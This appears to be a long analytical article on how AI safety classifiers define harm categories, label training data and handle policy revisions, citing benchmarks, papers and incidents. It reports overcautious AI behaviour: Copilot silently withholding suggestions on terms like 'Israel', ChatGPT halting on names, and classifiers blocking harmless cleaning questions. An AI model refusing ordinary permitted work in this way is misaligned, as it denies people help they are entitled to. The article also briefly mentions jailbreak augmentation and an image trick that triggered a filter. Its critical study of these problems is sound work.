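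Their paper also matches its categories to the MLCommons ones, but the matches are looser than they look. It pairs "Politics" with "Elections", though Meta's elections category concerns false information about how, when and where to vote, while the paper's politics category covers "extremist ops; false authority info; military disinfo". ("False authority info" could mean lies about officials or lies told in their name.) Two companies could therefore truthfully report that they cover the elections category while blocking almost entirely different things.

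| Taxonomy | Size | Medical advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, version 1.0 | 12 categories | Acceptable with a disclaimer | Voting advice needs a disclaimer |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 categories | Prohibited | Prohibits false information about voting |
| SingGuard | 26 risk categories, more than 80 finer types | Prohibits only health misinformation | Five categories, including insults to officials |
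| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 14 published categories and one that the paper leaves out | Safe if neutral | Extremism and some false information |

The medical advice column can determine whether an answer to a real request is classified as a violation. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The assistant answers that most adults can, that they should keep to the dose on each packet, and that they should ask a pharmacist if they take other medicines. The MLCommons standard accepts this answer because it refers the person to a professional. Under Llama Guard's text, the answer is a violation, even with a disclaimer, if it counts as "specialized" medical advice, a term Meta does not define.

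The MLCommons standard is sometimes stricter than Llama Guard. If the same person asks when the polls close and the assistant replies "8 pm", Llama Guard's elections category allows the answer as long as it is true, but the MLCommons standard rejects it for lacking a disclaimer. The standard also instructs annotators not to judge whether specialised advice is accurate, so a wrong dose passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and a correct dose fails without one. This is understandable, since annotators are rarely doctors but can all see whether a disclaimer is there. However, the rule then measures whether a disclaimer is present rather than how much danger the advice poses to the patient.

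### How too much gets in

A definition can be too broad from the start. One cause is that an entry covers things merely associated with the harm. The terrorist watchlist does this officially through its "exceptions", people listed only for a connection to a known or suspected terrorist.

The government keeps these people in a separate subset with milder consequences, which is better than mixing them with the suspects. But the uses of such a list can grow. The Threat Screening Center supplies the exceptions to the Departments of Homeland Security and State to support immigration and visa screening, and GAO reports that other uses are possible with approval, such as deciding who gets quicker security checks at airports.

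When GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, was new, its list of blocked terms included some based on association. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded most of the roughly 1,170 terms, which GitHub had shipped inside the software in scrambled form. Many were slurs, but others, such as "Israel" and "Palestine", are words that often appear near ugly arguments. When a blocked term appeared, Copilot offered no suggestion or explanation, so a programmer making a menu of countries might have thought the tool was broken. Years later, users on GitHub's forum were still reporting that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that dealt with gender.

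A category can also become too broad when it borrows a list written for another purpose. In 2019 Google researchers built C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models, and deleted every page that contained any term from a public list of "bad words". The stock-photo company Shutterstock had compiled the list to keep embarrassing terms out of its search suggestions. A broad list is fine for that, because a user who doesn't see a suggestion only has to type a few more letters. But it is a terrible way to decide which pages to keep, because it includes "sex", "rape" and "nipple" and so removes court reports and advice on breastfeeding.

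In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined what the filter had removed. They clustered 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in mainly sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White American English. The researchers identified dialects with a statistical model built from tweets, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the model alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

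The filter also deleted about 8% of the pages, 30 million out of 395 million, but about 21% of the text. It deleted any page that contained a listed word, and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

Practice has since changed unevenly. The Allen Institute for AI published a version of C4 without the word filter. RefinedWeb, a web dataset from 2023, excludes adult sites by their addresses rather than by the words on their pages. Meta still counted "dirty words" when it prepared the training data for Llama 3 in 2024, but it did so to find adult sites that its domain blocklist had missed.

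Borrowing a taxonomy can also cause omissions. MLCommons left bias out of its benchmark because the test consists of single questions and answers, and bias may only show over a longer exchange. That limit is reasonable for a test, but a company that copies the 12 categories into a classifier for long conversations also leaves out bias, even though its classifier may see the whole conversation.

Developers add some entries in a hurry after an incident. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". People soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented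 a sexual harassment allegation against him.

Blocking the names stopped these serious falsehoods, but it also stopped every true sentence about these men and anybody who shares their names. It also created a small weakness. The engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint type inside an image, and ChatGPT broke off when it read the picture. A record for the Hood entry would have listed the harm as "false claims that he took bribes", and it would have been hard to overlook how much more a ban on two common words covers.

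OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could write the name again within days. It still could not write several of the other names when journalists tried them that week. OpenAI said it might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but it did not publish the list or explain how a name gets onto it.

Another entry on Copilot's list followed an incident in 2021, when a programmer showed that Copilot would reproduce a famous function from the video game Quake III, including the swearing in its comments, and attach the wrong licence. Dolan-Gavitt later found the function's name among the blocked terms. The entry stopped the embarrassing demonstration but was too narrow to stop Copilot from copying other code.

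Vague residual categories let in whatever the named categories leave out. SingGuard's taxonomy has one for "other illegal sexual activities", which doesn't specify whose law applies. No list is complete, so the next dangerous request may fit none of the named categories, but it is better to send such requests to human review than to add a vague category for them. The MLCommons guidance takes roughly this approach by having annotators flag content they cannot decide on.

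An automatically written rule can name a subject without saying what would violate the rule. SingGuard's developers had a language model invent new rules to train the classifier on, and one worked example in *SingGuard* includes a rule headed "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments". Given a photograph of a rhinoceros near water, the classifier concludes that the rule is relevant but that nothing in it makes the picture unsafe. A classifier that applied the rule more literally might have blocked the photograph, because the rule doesn't say what is prohibited.

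Unnecessary rules may also make a model apply the necessary ones less reliably. The same developers found that their model was more reliable when it checked content against each category separately than when it read all the rules together, because unrelated rules diluted the evidence and made it miss violations. They designed a way to keep the rules separate inside the model. A team without such a method has reason to be wary of adding a category just in case.

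### Has "safety" itself become too wide?

Each of those mistakes concerns a particular entry, but the creep that Fearnley and Habli describe affects "safety", the word at the top of the taxonomy. Their baseline is safety science, the engineering tradition behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that tradition a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health mostly means injury, death or severe psychological damage.

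They find that people who discuss AI now apply the word "safety" much more widely. The British government's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties". Others use the word for the risk that a future AI system escapes human control. The threshold for harm to health has also dropped to include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. This wider meaning affects classifiers' categories, since some researchers argue that safety benchmarks should include offensive language and sexual content because of their effect on mental wellbeing.

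A broad definition of safety can stop the word from distinguishing anything. When the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit brought in human rights and the UN's development goals, the philosopher John Tasioulas said that safety now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also warn that conflating safety with other good properties makes it harder to weigh them against each other. The problem is acute for a classifier, which may give a nerve gas recipe and a rude joke the same label, "unsafe".

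Their evidence shows more clearly that the word has a broad meaning than that its meaning has broadened. They compare one field's definition with another field's current usage, and they acknowledge that their account covers this change of context as well as change over time. AI researchers were using "AI safety" to mean the risk of losing control of advanced systems well before chatbots became popular, so that meaning may reflect little creep within the field.

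One could object that some of the new categories exist because some harms are new, and Fearnley and Habli accept much of this. They attribute the expansion largely to the technology, and give deepfakes as an example of a harm that needed a new concept. They also see benefits, such as developers having to spell out which harms they mean. But some of the evidence for new harms is weaker than it looks. They cite Qiu and colleagues' *EmoAgent* (2025) as finding that more than 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots deteriorated mentally. The study used simulated users, so the figure is a share of simulations and is weak evidence of how often this happens to people.

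A policy writer can test a proposed widening of a definition with the case that prompted it. If the old definition already covers that case, the classifier made an error and the definition should stay as it is. If it doesn't, the writer should try to say who was hurt and how. If the writer can only point to an upsetting subject, the widening is probably creep. If there is a real victim, the writer should draft the narrowest rule that covers what happened, then run both that rule and the proposed one on a sample of ordinary requests. Supporters of the broader rule need to justify catching any harmless requests that the narrower one doesn't.

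Sexual deepfakes pass this test. The MLCommons category for sex-related crimes lists "nonconsensual sharing of sexually intimate content", with revenge porn as the example. Someone who asks an image generator for a nude picture of a classmate has not shared anything yet, and the classmate never posed. The listed example does not clearly cover this victim, and a rule against making sexual images of real people without their consent would catch few innocent requests.

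SingGuard's entry for "malicious caricature" of officials is a poor fit for a list meant to prevent injury and crime. The harm is a politician's embarrassment, and the rule could catch a good share of political cartoons. A company might still need the entry because it operates where the law restricts mockery of leaders. The entry record should then give legal compliance as the reason, so that a company borrowing the list in another country knows to leave the entry out.

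## Labelling examples and training the classifier

A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples. People can label requests one at a time, or a language model can generate labelled examples from the policy text. With either method, the classifier can learn a different boundary from the one set by the rule.

### From a rule to training data

Human labelling is slow, so language models now do much of it. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that the Singapore government uses on text mixing English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They compared six models with six human annotators and used the three models that best matched the annotators to label the whole dataset, including 26,207 training texts. The annotators' judgement therefore affected the training data mainly through the choice of models. If all six annotators had misread the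 taxonomy in the same way, the comparison would have favoured models that misread it that way too.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic generate training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted classes of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted classes include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The researchers use a model without the usual refusal training to write requests that span these classes, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. They train the classifiers on all these examples and a pool of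 harmless material.

Sharma and colleagues call the permitted classes essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The question about vinegar and bleach would fall under the properties of household chemicals, so the classifier would be trained on similar harmless examples. If someone moved that class to the restricted list by mistake, the generator would write hundreds of ordinary cleaning questions, all labelled harmful, and the next step would repeat them in French, in slang and inside role-plays. A human annotator might question the rule after seeing dozens of these examples, but the automatic filter would keep them all because it removes only refusals.

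*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier trained from a constitution. Its developers generated 1,259,451 records, of which about 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a restricted class, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. If the 440,545 harmful records were spread evenly over 100 subcategories, one wrong line in the constitution would produce about 4,400 wrong labels. The developers set aside some 32,000 records for evaluation and testing, but these come from the same constitution, so a classifier that had learned the mistake would still score well on them.

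Creating more examples can also introduce errors that are not in the list. Tan and colleagues used a model to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but dropped the translations because they made the classifier worse. After reading some of them, they suspected that the model had often lost the toxicity or missed the context. If a translated comment loses its insult but keeps its "unsafe" label, the classifier learns to block harmless text.

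Errors in generated data are at least easier to trace than errors in human labels, particularly if the annotators' standards have changed. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on sorting Portuguese legal communications, describes a system that first writes a specification, which includes details such as the type of act and the deadline. Code derives the labels from that specification under fixed rules, and then the system generates text to match. The developers identify each version of the rules by a hash, a short code that changes whenever the rules do. A safety team that worked this way could find every example that came from a faulty rule.

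### Standards that change during grading

People often work out what they think a rule means by applying it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners with experience of building on language models use a tool for grading a model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out well-known names from 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose their criteria and mark outputs as good or bad while thinking aloud.

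Participants needed criteria to grade, but they learned which criteria they wanted by grading. One participant who graded before choosing any criteria found rules that were missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. Participants who had graded first still kept refining their criteria, and several people changed earlier grades.

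The study by Shankar and colleagues is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but it does not show well how much, because it had only nine volunteers and no comparison group and did not count the changed grades. The participants were also inventing their own criteria, whereas a safety annotator applies someone else's rule. The finding therefore applies best to policy writers, and to annotators who have only a one-sentence definition and must work out the rest themselves.

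Suppose an annotator labels "Which two cleaners should never go together?" as acceptable on Monday. By Wednesday she has read several requests from people who clearly want to harm someone with the fumes, and she starts flagging every question whose answer names a pair of products. The training set now contains opposite labels for nearly identical questions, even though nobody has edited the rule.

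Her new standard may be better or worse than the old one. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports a similar change in people's criteria once they had seen outputs. For example, participants became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. The paper raises the question of how much of the change was real refinement and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. A team can benefit from criteria drift by holding a trial round in which annotators are free to change their minds. It should then write down the standard they reach and regrade the trial examples before adding any of them to the training set.

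### When clear violations become rare

An annotator's standard can also shift when certain kinds of items disappear from the queue. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked Harvard students to judge long series of items, for example by deciding whether each dot on a scale from purple to blue was blue. The share of items from the target end of the scale stayed the same for some participants and changed partway through for others.

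| Study | People analysed | Items each person judged | Change in the share of target items | What happened to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | 1,000 dots | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 3, with some people told or paid to be consistent | 91 | 800 dots | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 4, with a sudden drop for some people | 37 | 800 dots | 50% to 6% | Widened |
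| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces, threatening or not | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals, acceptable or not | 33% to about 4% | Widened |

The last study comes closest to safety labelling. One of its ambiguous proposals was to give participants a plant, tell them that it cures itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching instead. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people grew more likely to reject ambiguous ones. In the groups that saw a constant mix of proposals, the threshold for rejection did not change.

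The same thing can easily happen to safety annotators. Once a classifier blocks the obvious poisoning requests before they reach the review queue, annotators see mostly harmless questions about cleaning bathroom floors or chemistry homework, and a slightly odd question about fumes may start to look dangerous. If they flag it, the next classifier learns the wider category. A wave of real attacks could have the opposite effect, as in Study 5, and make borderline requests look harmless.

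One reason for doubt is that the students had no written definition of "blue" or "unethical", while annotators have a policy. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment in which 48 people recruited online were given a written description and examples of two kinds of shape, one rounded and one bumpy. The researchers then cut the share of rounded shapes from 50% to 10%. Among people who started without feedback on their answers, the "rounded" category still widened, so a definition and a few examples were not enough to keep even a simple shape category stable.

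Feedback reversed the effect in another experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 51 people and the coloured dots. Participants who learned after every answer whether they were right called fewer dots blue once blue became rare. A safety team whose labellers did the same would miss violations. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that the category narrowed with feedback. Without feedback, it found only a slight widening, too weak to rule out chance. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, found no support for training people with feedback to stop them missing rare fakes.

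Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the widening is universal. They point to earlier studies in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a changing mix of two categories. It favoured the common category, identifying all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. The network had a single hidden unit, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, but it is a reason not to assume that models drift the way people do.

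Annotators usually get little immediate feedback, so widening is the more likely danger for them. But none of these experiments used a safety policy, and an annotator with a detailed rule and months of practice may shift much less than a student in a single session.

### What 95% agreement can hide

Teams often check their labels by having two people label the same requests and counting how often they agree. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each label the same 1,000 requests.

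| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Ana passes | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Ana and Ben agree on 950 of the 1,000 requests, or 95%, but 925 of those are requests that neither flagged. Of the 75 requests that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 25. If a classifier were trained on Ana's labels, Ben would disagree with half of the examples it learned as violations.

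Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If Ana and Ben each flagged 5% of requests at random, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 of them and both pass 0.95 × 0.95, which makes 90.5% agreement in total. Kappa is the actual agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. By a common rule of thumb, 0.47 is "moderate".

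Kappa also doesn't show whether one labeller is applying a wider rule than the other. Suppose that Ana flags 75 requests and Ben flags only 25, all of which Ana flags too. They still agree on 95% of requests, and kappa is 0.48, almost the same as before. But Ana's rule is now consistently wider than Ben's, whereas in the table neither labeller is stricter. A team needs the counts as well as kappa to tell these cases apart.

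### How consistently language models apply a taxonomy

The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts news of harm involving AI into categories. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares how two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents under five taxonomies. The experts often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

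Without any changes to their instructions, several models matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on three of the five taxonomies. On the AI Act levels, however, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the experts' level on all five taxonomies.

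With 10 incidents, a single changed answer moves some of these scores by ten percentage points. The researchers also tested the clarifications on the same incidents that had prompted them, and they plan to hold back a separate set next time. The human benchmark was also rather low, because it measured how often the two experts agreed before talking, whereas the models were scored on agreement with the verdict the experts reached afterwards. If two experts agree on seven incidents out of 10 and then settle each of the others in favour of one of them, their initial answers match the final verdict on an average of 8.5 incidents each. A model that matched the verdict on seven incidents would equal the benchmark but do worse than the average expert.

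The pilot also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own answer 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. A team that labels each example once with the less consistent model would train its classifier on this variation without seeing it.

In a larger test, *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) had three models label the same texts under competing published definitions, and also under rewordings that left a definition's requirements unchanged. For terrorism, switching definitions changed between 22% and 41% of the labels, depending on the model, so the models were evidently using the definitions. But rewording alone changed 11% to 14%, which is a lot when it should change none. Two of the models had correctly answered at least 94% of questions about the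 rules for terrorism and three other concepts, so being able to explain a rule did not guarantee applying it consistently. The texts came from a collection chosen to include disputed cases, and ordinary traffic would probably produce lower figures.

For hate speech, switching definitions changed only 3% to 5% of labels, but no model flagged more than 3.3% of those texts under any definition. As with Ana and Ben, most of the agreement was about texts that nobody would flag.

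Labelling in batches also made the labels inconsistent. Mamaev and colleagues sent texts to Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 at a time. Under one definition of fake news, it marked every claim in four of the 12 batches as impossible to decide and excluded every claim in the other eight. When they reran one of the four, all 50 labels flipped. The claims lacked the facts that the definition required, so the model had to choose how to treat missing information, and it apparently made that choice once per batch.

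Models also start with an existing understanding of a category, which prompting may not correct. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models, none of them a leading one by then, on five sets of comments labelled for toxicity or hate speech. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes the models had made when given just the name of the category. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different dataset, the models changed how much they flagged but stayed about as confident as before, so low confidence is a poor indicator of a wrong definition.

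Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because accuracy varied by 17 percentage points across definitions and 5 across models. But the 17-point spread comes from a single dataset. Averaged over the datasets, the best and worst definitions were about six points apart, much the same as the best and worst models. Even so, in simulations for *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) found that more accurate labelling did not by itself remove the bias that a badly defined category causes.

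### Checks during labelling

The simplest check is to mix a fixed set of reference cases into every batch without marking them. The set should include clear violations, clearly harmless requests and several borderline cases, such as the question about which cleaners should never go together. If most annotators passed that question in March and flag it in June under the same rule, their standard has changed. When language models do the labelling, the team should also put the same cases into different batches, which would have exposed the fake news labels that flipped.

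Adding enough clear violations to keep their share steady from batch to batch should also reduce the pressure to widen or narrow the category, since participants in Levari's stable-mix groups kept the same boundary. The drawback is that annotators spend time on requests whose answers the team already knows, some of them unpleasant to read. Discussing the results at the end of a batch is probably better than correcting each answer immediately, given the effect of immediate feedback in Lyu's experiments. Reference cases need updating when the rule changes, and they cannot replace a sample of live decisions, because they cover only what somebody thought to include.

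A disagreement report should count, for each category, the requests both annotators flagged and the requests each flagged alone. Ana and Ben's 50 disagreements might include 40 about household products and 10 spread over the other categories. If Ana alone flagged nearly all of the disputed requests, she may be reading the rule too broadly. If the disputed flags are split evenly between them, the wording is more likely at fault, and retraining either annotator would achieve little.

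Taking a majority vote on a disputed request produces a label but doesn't clarify the rule. For *BELLS-O*, a benchmark for safety filters, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) were more careful. Two of them approved each of the 1,400 requests in a test set and reviewed their disagreements together. That worked for people who had designed the taxonomy and could leave out borderline requests, but annotators have to label the borderline requests they receive.

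When labellers disagree about an example, the dispute should go to the owner of the entry. For the bathroom question, the owner would decide whether a warning about chlorine counts as help with making it. The owner would then add the question and the reason for the decision to the entry record, and include the question in the reference cases for the next batch.

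## Changing a definition that is already in use

Suppose the owner of the household-products entry decides that a warning about chlorine does not count as help with making it, and narrows the rule to "Do not help anyone expose a person to toxic gas". Until someone retrains the model, it will still refuse questions about vinegar and bleach. This is version lag, in which one part of a system still uses an earlier version of the definition after another part has been updated.

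### What a revision has to reach

| Part | How it can stay on the old version | What updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | A reviewers' workbook or a public help page keeps the old wording | Editing every document that states the rule |
| Labels | Training examples keep the verdicts that annotators gave under the old rule | Relabelling the affected examples |
| Trained model | Nobody has retrained it since the labels changed | Retraining |
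| Threshold | The team chose it to suit the old model's scores | Choosing it again for the new model |
| Test set | Its "correct" answers come from the old rule | Relabelling the affected test cases |
| Copies | Another product or company runs an earlier download | Telling whoever holds a copy, and checking which version they run |

The threshold is easy to forget because it is only a number, with no reference to the rule. Suppose the old model scored the bathroom question 0.83 and a request for help gassing a neighbour 0.95. After retraining on corrected labels, the scores are 0.20 and 0.65. The new model separates the two requests far better, but if the team leaves the threshold at 0.7, both get through.

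Copies are the hardest part to update, because the people who maintain the definition may not control them. The terrorist watchlist's records did not always reach every screening system, even though all those systems belonged to one government. A company that publishes its classifier for anyone to download cannot retrain the downloaded copies.

### Three thousand old labels and five hundred new ones

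Suppose the company has 50,000 labelled training examples, and the revision changes the correct label for 3,000 of them, all questions about household fumes that the old rule prohibited and the new one permits. The team writes 500 new examples of such questions, labels them safe, adds them to the training set and retrains the model, but does not change the old labels. The training set now has six of these questions labelled under the old rule for every one labelled under the new rule.

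A classifier that learns to estimate probabilities will tend to score a question of this kind close to the share of similar examples with the label "unsafe":

3,000 / (3,000 + 500) ≈ 0.86

With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier still blocks the bathroom question. The team would need about 1,300 new examples to bring the score just below the threshold, and 27,000 to lower it to 0.1. Relabelling the 3,000 old examples would bring it close to zero without any new ones.

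This calculation assumes that the classifier cannot distinguish the old examples from the new ones. If a language model wrote the 500 new questions in neat, complete sentences, the classifier might learn that neatly written questions about bleach are safe and keep blocking the harmless ones that real users type in a hurry.

The usual accuracy test would not reveal either problem. If the test set comes from the same data and nobody has relabelled it, about 6% of its labels are now wrong. A classifier that still applied the old definition could score 100%, while one that applied the new definition perfectly would score about 94%. A team that keeps the higher-scoring model would therefore discard the correct one.

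The team can find the 3,000 examples without rereading all 50,000. If each example is stored with the name of the entry its label was based on and the version of the rule, the team can look them up. Otherwise, a language model can label every example twice, once under each version of the policy, and people can read the ones whose labels differ.

*SingGuard* did a larger job of this sort when it mapped the categories of public safety datasets onto its own taxonomy. It had a model check every mapped label, re-annotated the ones the model rejected, and set ambiguous cases aside. For data without usable labels, it combined the verdicts of several models, which was more than 90% accurate on examples that people had labelled. That accuracy is respectable for building a large corpus, but at 90%, a fresh pass over all 50,000 examples would produce 5,000 wrong labels, more than the number the revision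 changed. It is safer to relabel only the examples that the revision affects, and to have people check them.

### Does new policy text change the verdict?

Policy-conditioned classifiers are supposed to avoid most of this work, because the owner edits the rule and the classifier reads the new version with the next request. This works only if the classifier's verdicts change when the rule does. *SingGuard* warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee this, because a classifier may have learned to link the look of the content directly to a label.

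OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for two open classifiers of this type. In the main test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and asked for a verdict under each. An input counted as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. OpenAI calls this measure multi-policy accuracy. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses internally, 52.2%. The general-purpose model from which OpenAI developed the larger classifier scored 32.5%, so training a model to work from a policy helped.

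These figures understate how accurate the models are on individual policies. If each input came with five policies and the model's errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each policy would produce a score of about 46%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't reliably calculate the accuracy per policy. The test also doesn't involve editing a policy to see whether the verdict changes. It measures how well a model applies several policies together, which is related to, but not the same as, how well it handles a revised policy.

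OpenAI also tested the models on a moderation dataset it had released in 2022, using its internal policies but adapting one of them to account for later changes. Without such an adjustment, a model that correctly followed the current policy would have been marked wrong for disagreeing with outdated labels. Both open models scored 82.9% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. An advantage of policy-conditioned classifiers is that a tester can give them an older policy to match an older test set. Still, even the company that wrote the policies had to deal with version lag in its own test data.

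Version lag can return when smaller classifiers screen content first. OpenAI says that reasoning through a policy takes too much time and computing power to apply to everything on a platform, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner assesses. If those classifiers were trained on the old rule, they may never pass on content that only the new rule prohibits. Narrowing the rule causes less trouble, because the classifiers just pass on more harmless content than necessary. OpenAI adds that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-conditioned models, so some companies will have good reason to keep relabelling.

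### The same image under different policies

A more direct test keeps the content fixed and changes the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 62 pairs of images. Each pair contained an image that was harmful by ordinary standards and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for instance by replacing a weapon with a camera. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies, ranging from one under which every image was safe to one that prohibited showing a kiss.

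The researchers trained a model under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, the model called every image safe under all five policies. This failure is not very informative, because every answer in the training data was "safe" and the model could fit that data without using the policy text.

Fine-tuning on the strictest policy is a fairer test. It raised the model's score under that policy from 70 to 84 and changed its scores under the other four by less than seven points in either direction. Scores under the two most permissive policies fell by about seven points and one point. Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe, but seven points is only about eight images. A bigger concern is that their own method barely improved on the model they started with. Its best version, which used reinforcement learning to reward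 verdicts that matched the policy, averaged 49.4 across the five policies, against 48.7 for the original model.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 2,000 cases, 265 images and 28 policies. The policies combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as social media, family products and medical education, so one may allow nudity in a medical picture while another prohibits it everywhere. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. Fixed rules then turned those facts into a verdict for each policy. Nearly every image is safe under some of its policies and unsafe under others.

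Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that always blocks therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

| Model | Accuracy, first set of policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Policy Shift Score, first set | Policy Shift Score, held-out |
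|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | not measured | not measured |

Llama Guard 4 was right about half the time but almost never got both halves of a pair right. It evidently gave most images the same verdict regardless of the policy. The model that Piao and colleagues trained to adapt to policies did little better, with an average Policy Shift Score of 4%.

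PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues trained, had the best average scores. But it was trained on the same family of policies as the first set, and its accuracy fell by 16 points on the held-out policies, where Gemini was more accurate without any such training. People did about as well on both sets. For a company that is about to change its rules, the held-out results matter more, because the classifier will not have seen the revised policy. PolicyShiftGuard still handled paired cases better than Gemini on the held-out policies, so the training did help it respond to policy changes.

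Song and colleagues trained their model on matched pairs and penalised it unless it gave the image a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the policy that blocked it. The extra examples were not enough on their own. Without the penalty, average F1 dropped from 76.9% to 59.2%, lower than before the extra training.

Both benchmarks use still images and policies that researchers wrote for them, and the policies in the larger one are mostly short, structured and in English. A company's real policy may be longer and messier. Newer general-purpose models may also do better than the ones in the table. In *SingGuard*'s own test of changed rules, which includes text as well as images, accuracy rose from about 65% for the base model to 74% for the classifier built from it, so about one verdict in four was still wrong. Policy-conditioned classifiers can greatly reduce the work of a revision, but a team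 should test new policy text about as carefully as a new model.

### How redefinition changes the count

A revision that works as intended can still mislead anyone who compares the number of flags before and after it. In 2025 the Trump administration began designating Latin American drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations, which made many people connected with them eligible for the terrorist watchlist. Border officers had recorded an average of 360 encounters a year with people on the list during Trump's first term, according to The Washington Times (2025). They recorded 416 in May 2025 alone and 957 that September.

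In *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, Giaritelli (2026) reported a projection of 12,292 encounters for the year, 16 times as many as before, and attributed the rise to the cartel designations. This implies an earlier figure of about 770 a year.

Border Patrol arrests at the southern border fell to a 55-year low in the 2025 fiscal year, and 922 of the 957 encounters in September involved people using legal crossings from Mexico, so a rise in illegal crossings would not explain the increase. The figures also count encounters rather than people, so a lorry driver who crosses every week can appear many times.

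The new entries were a small addition to the list. Power 107's *Feds prevent 6,525 known, suspected terrorists from entering US* quotes the director of the National Counterterrorism Center as saying the center had identified and added more than 35,000 people by October 2025. Even if all of them had cartel or gang connections, they would make up only a few per cent of a list of more than a million people. They presumably had such a large effect on the count because people with ties to Mexican cartels cross the Mexican border far more often than most others on the list.

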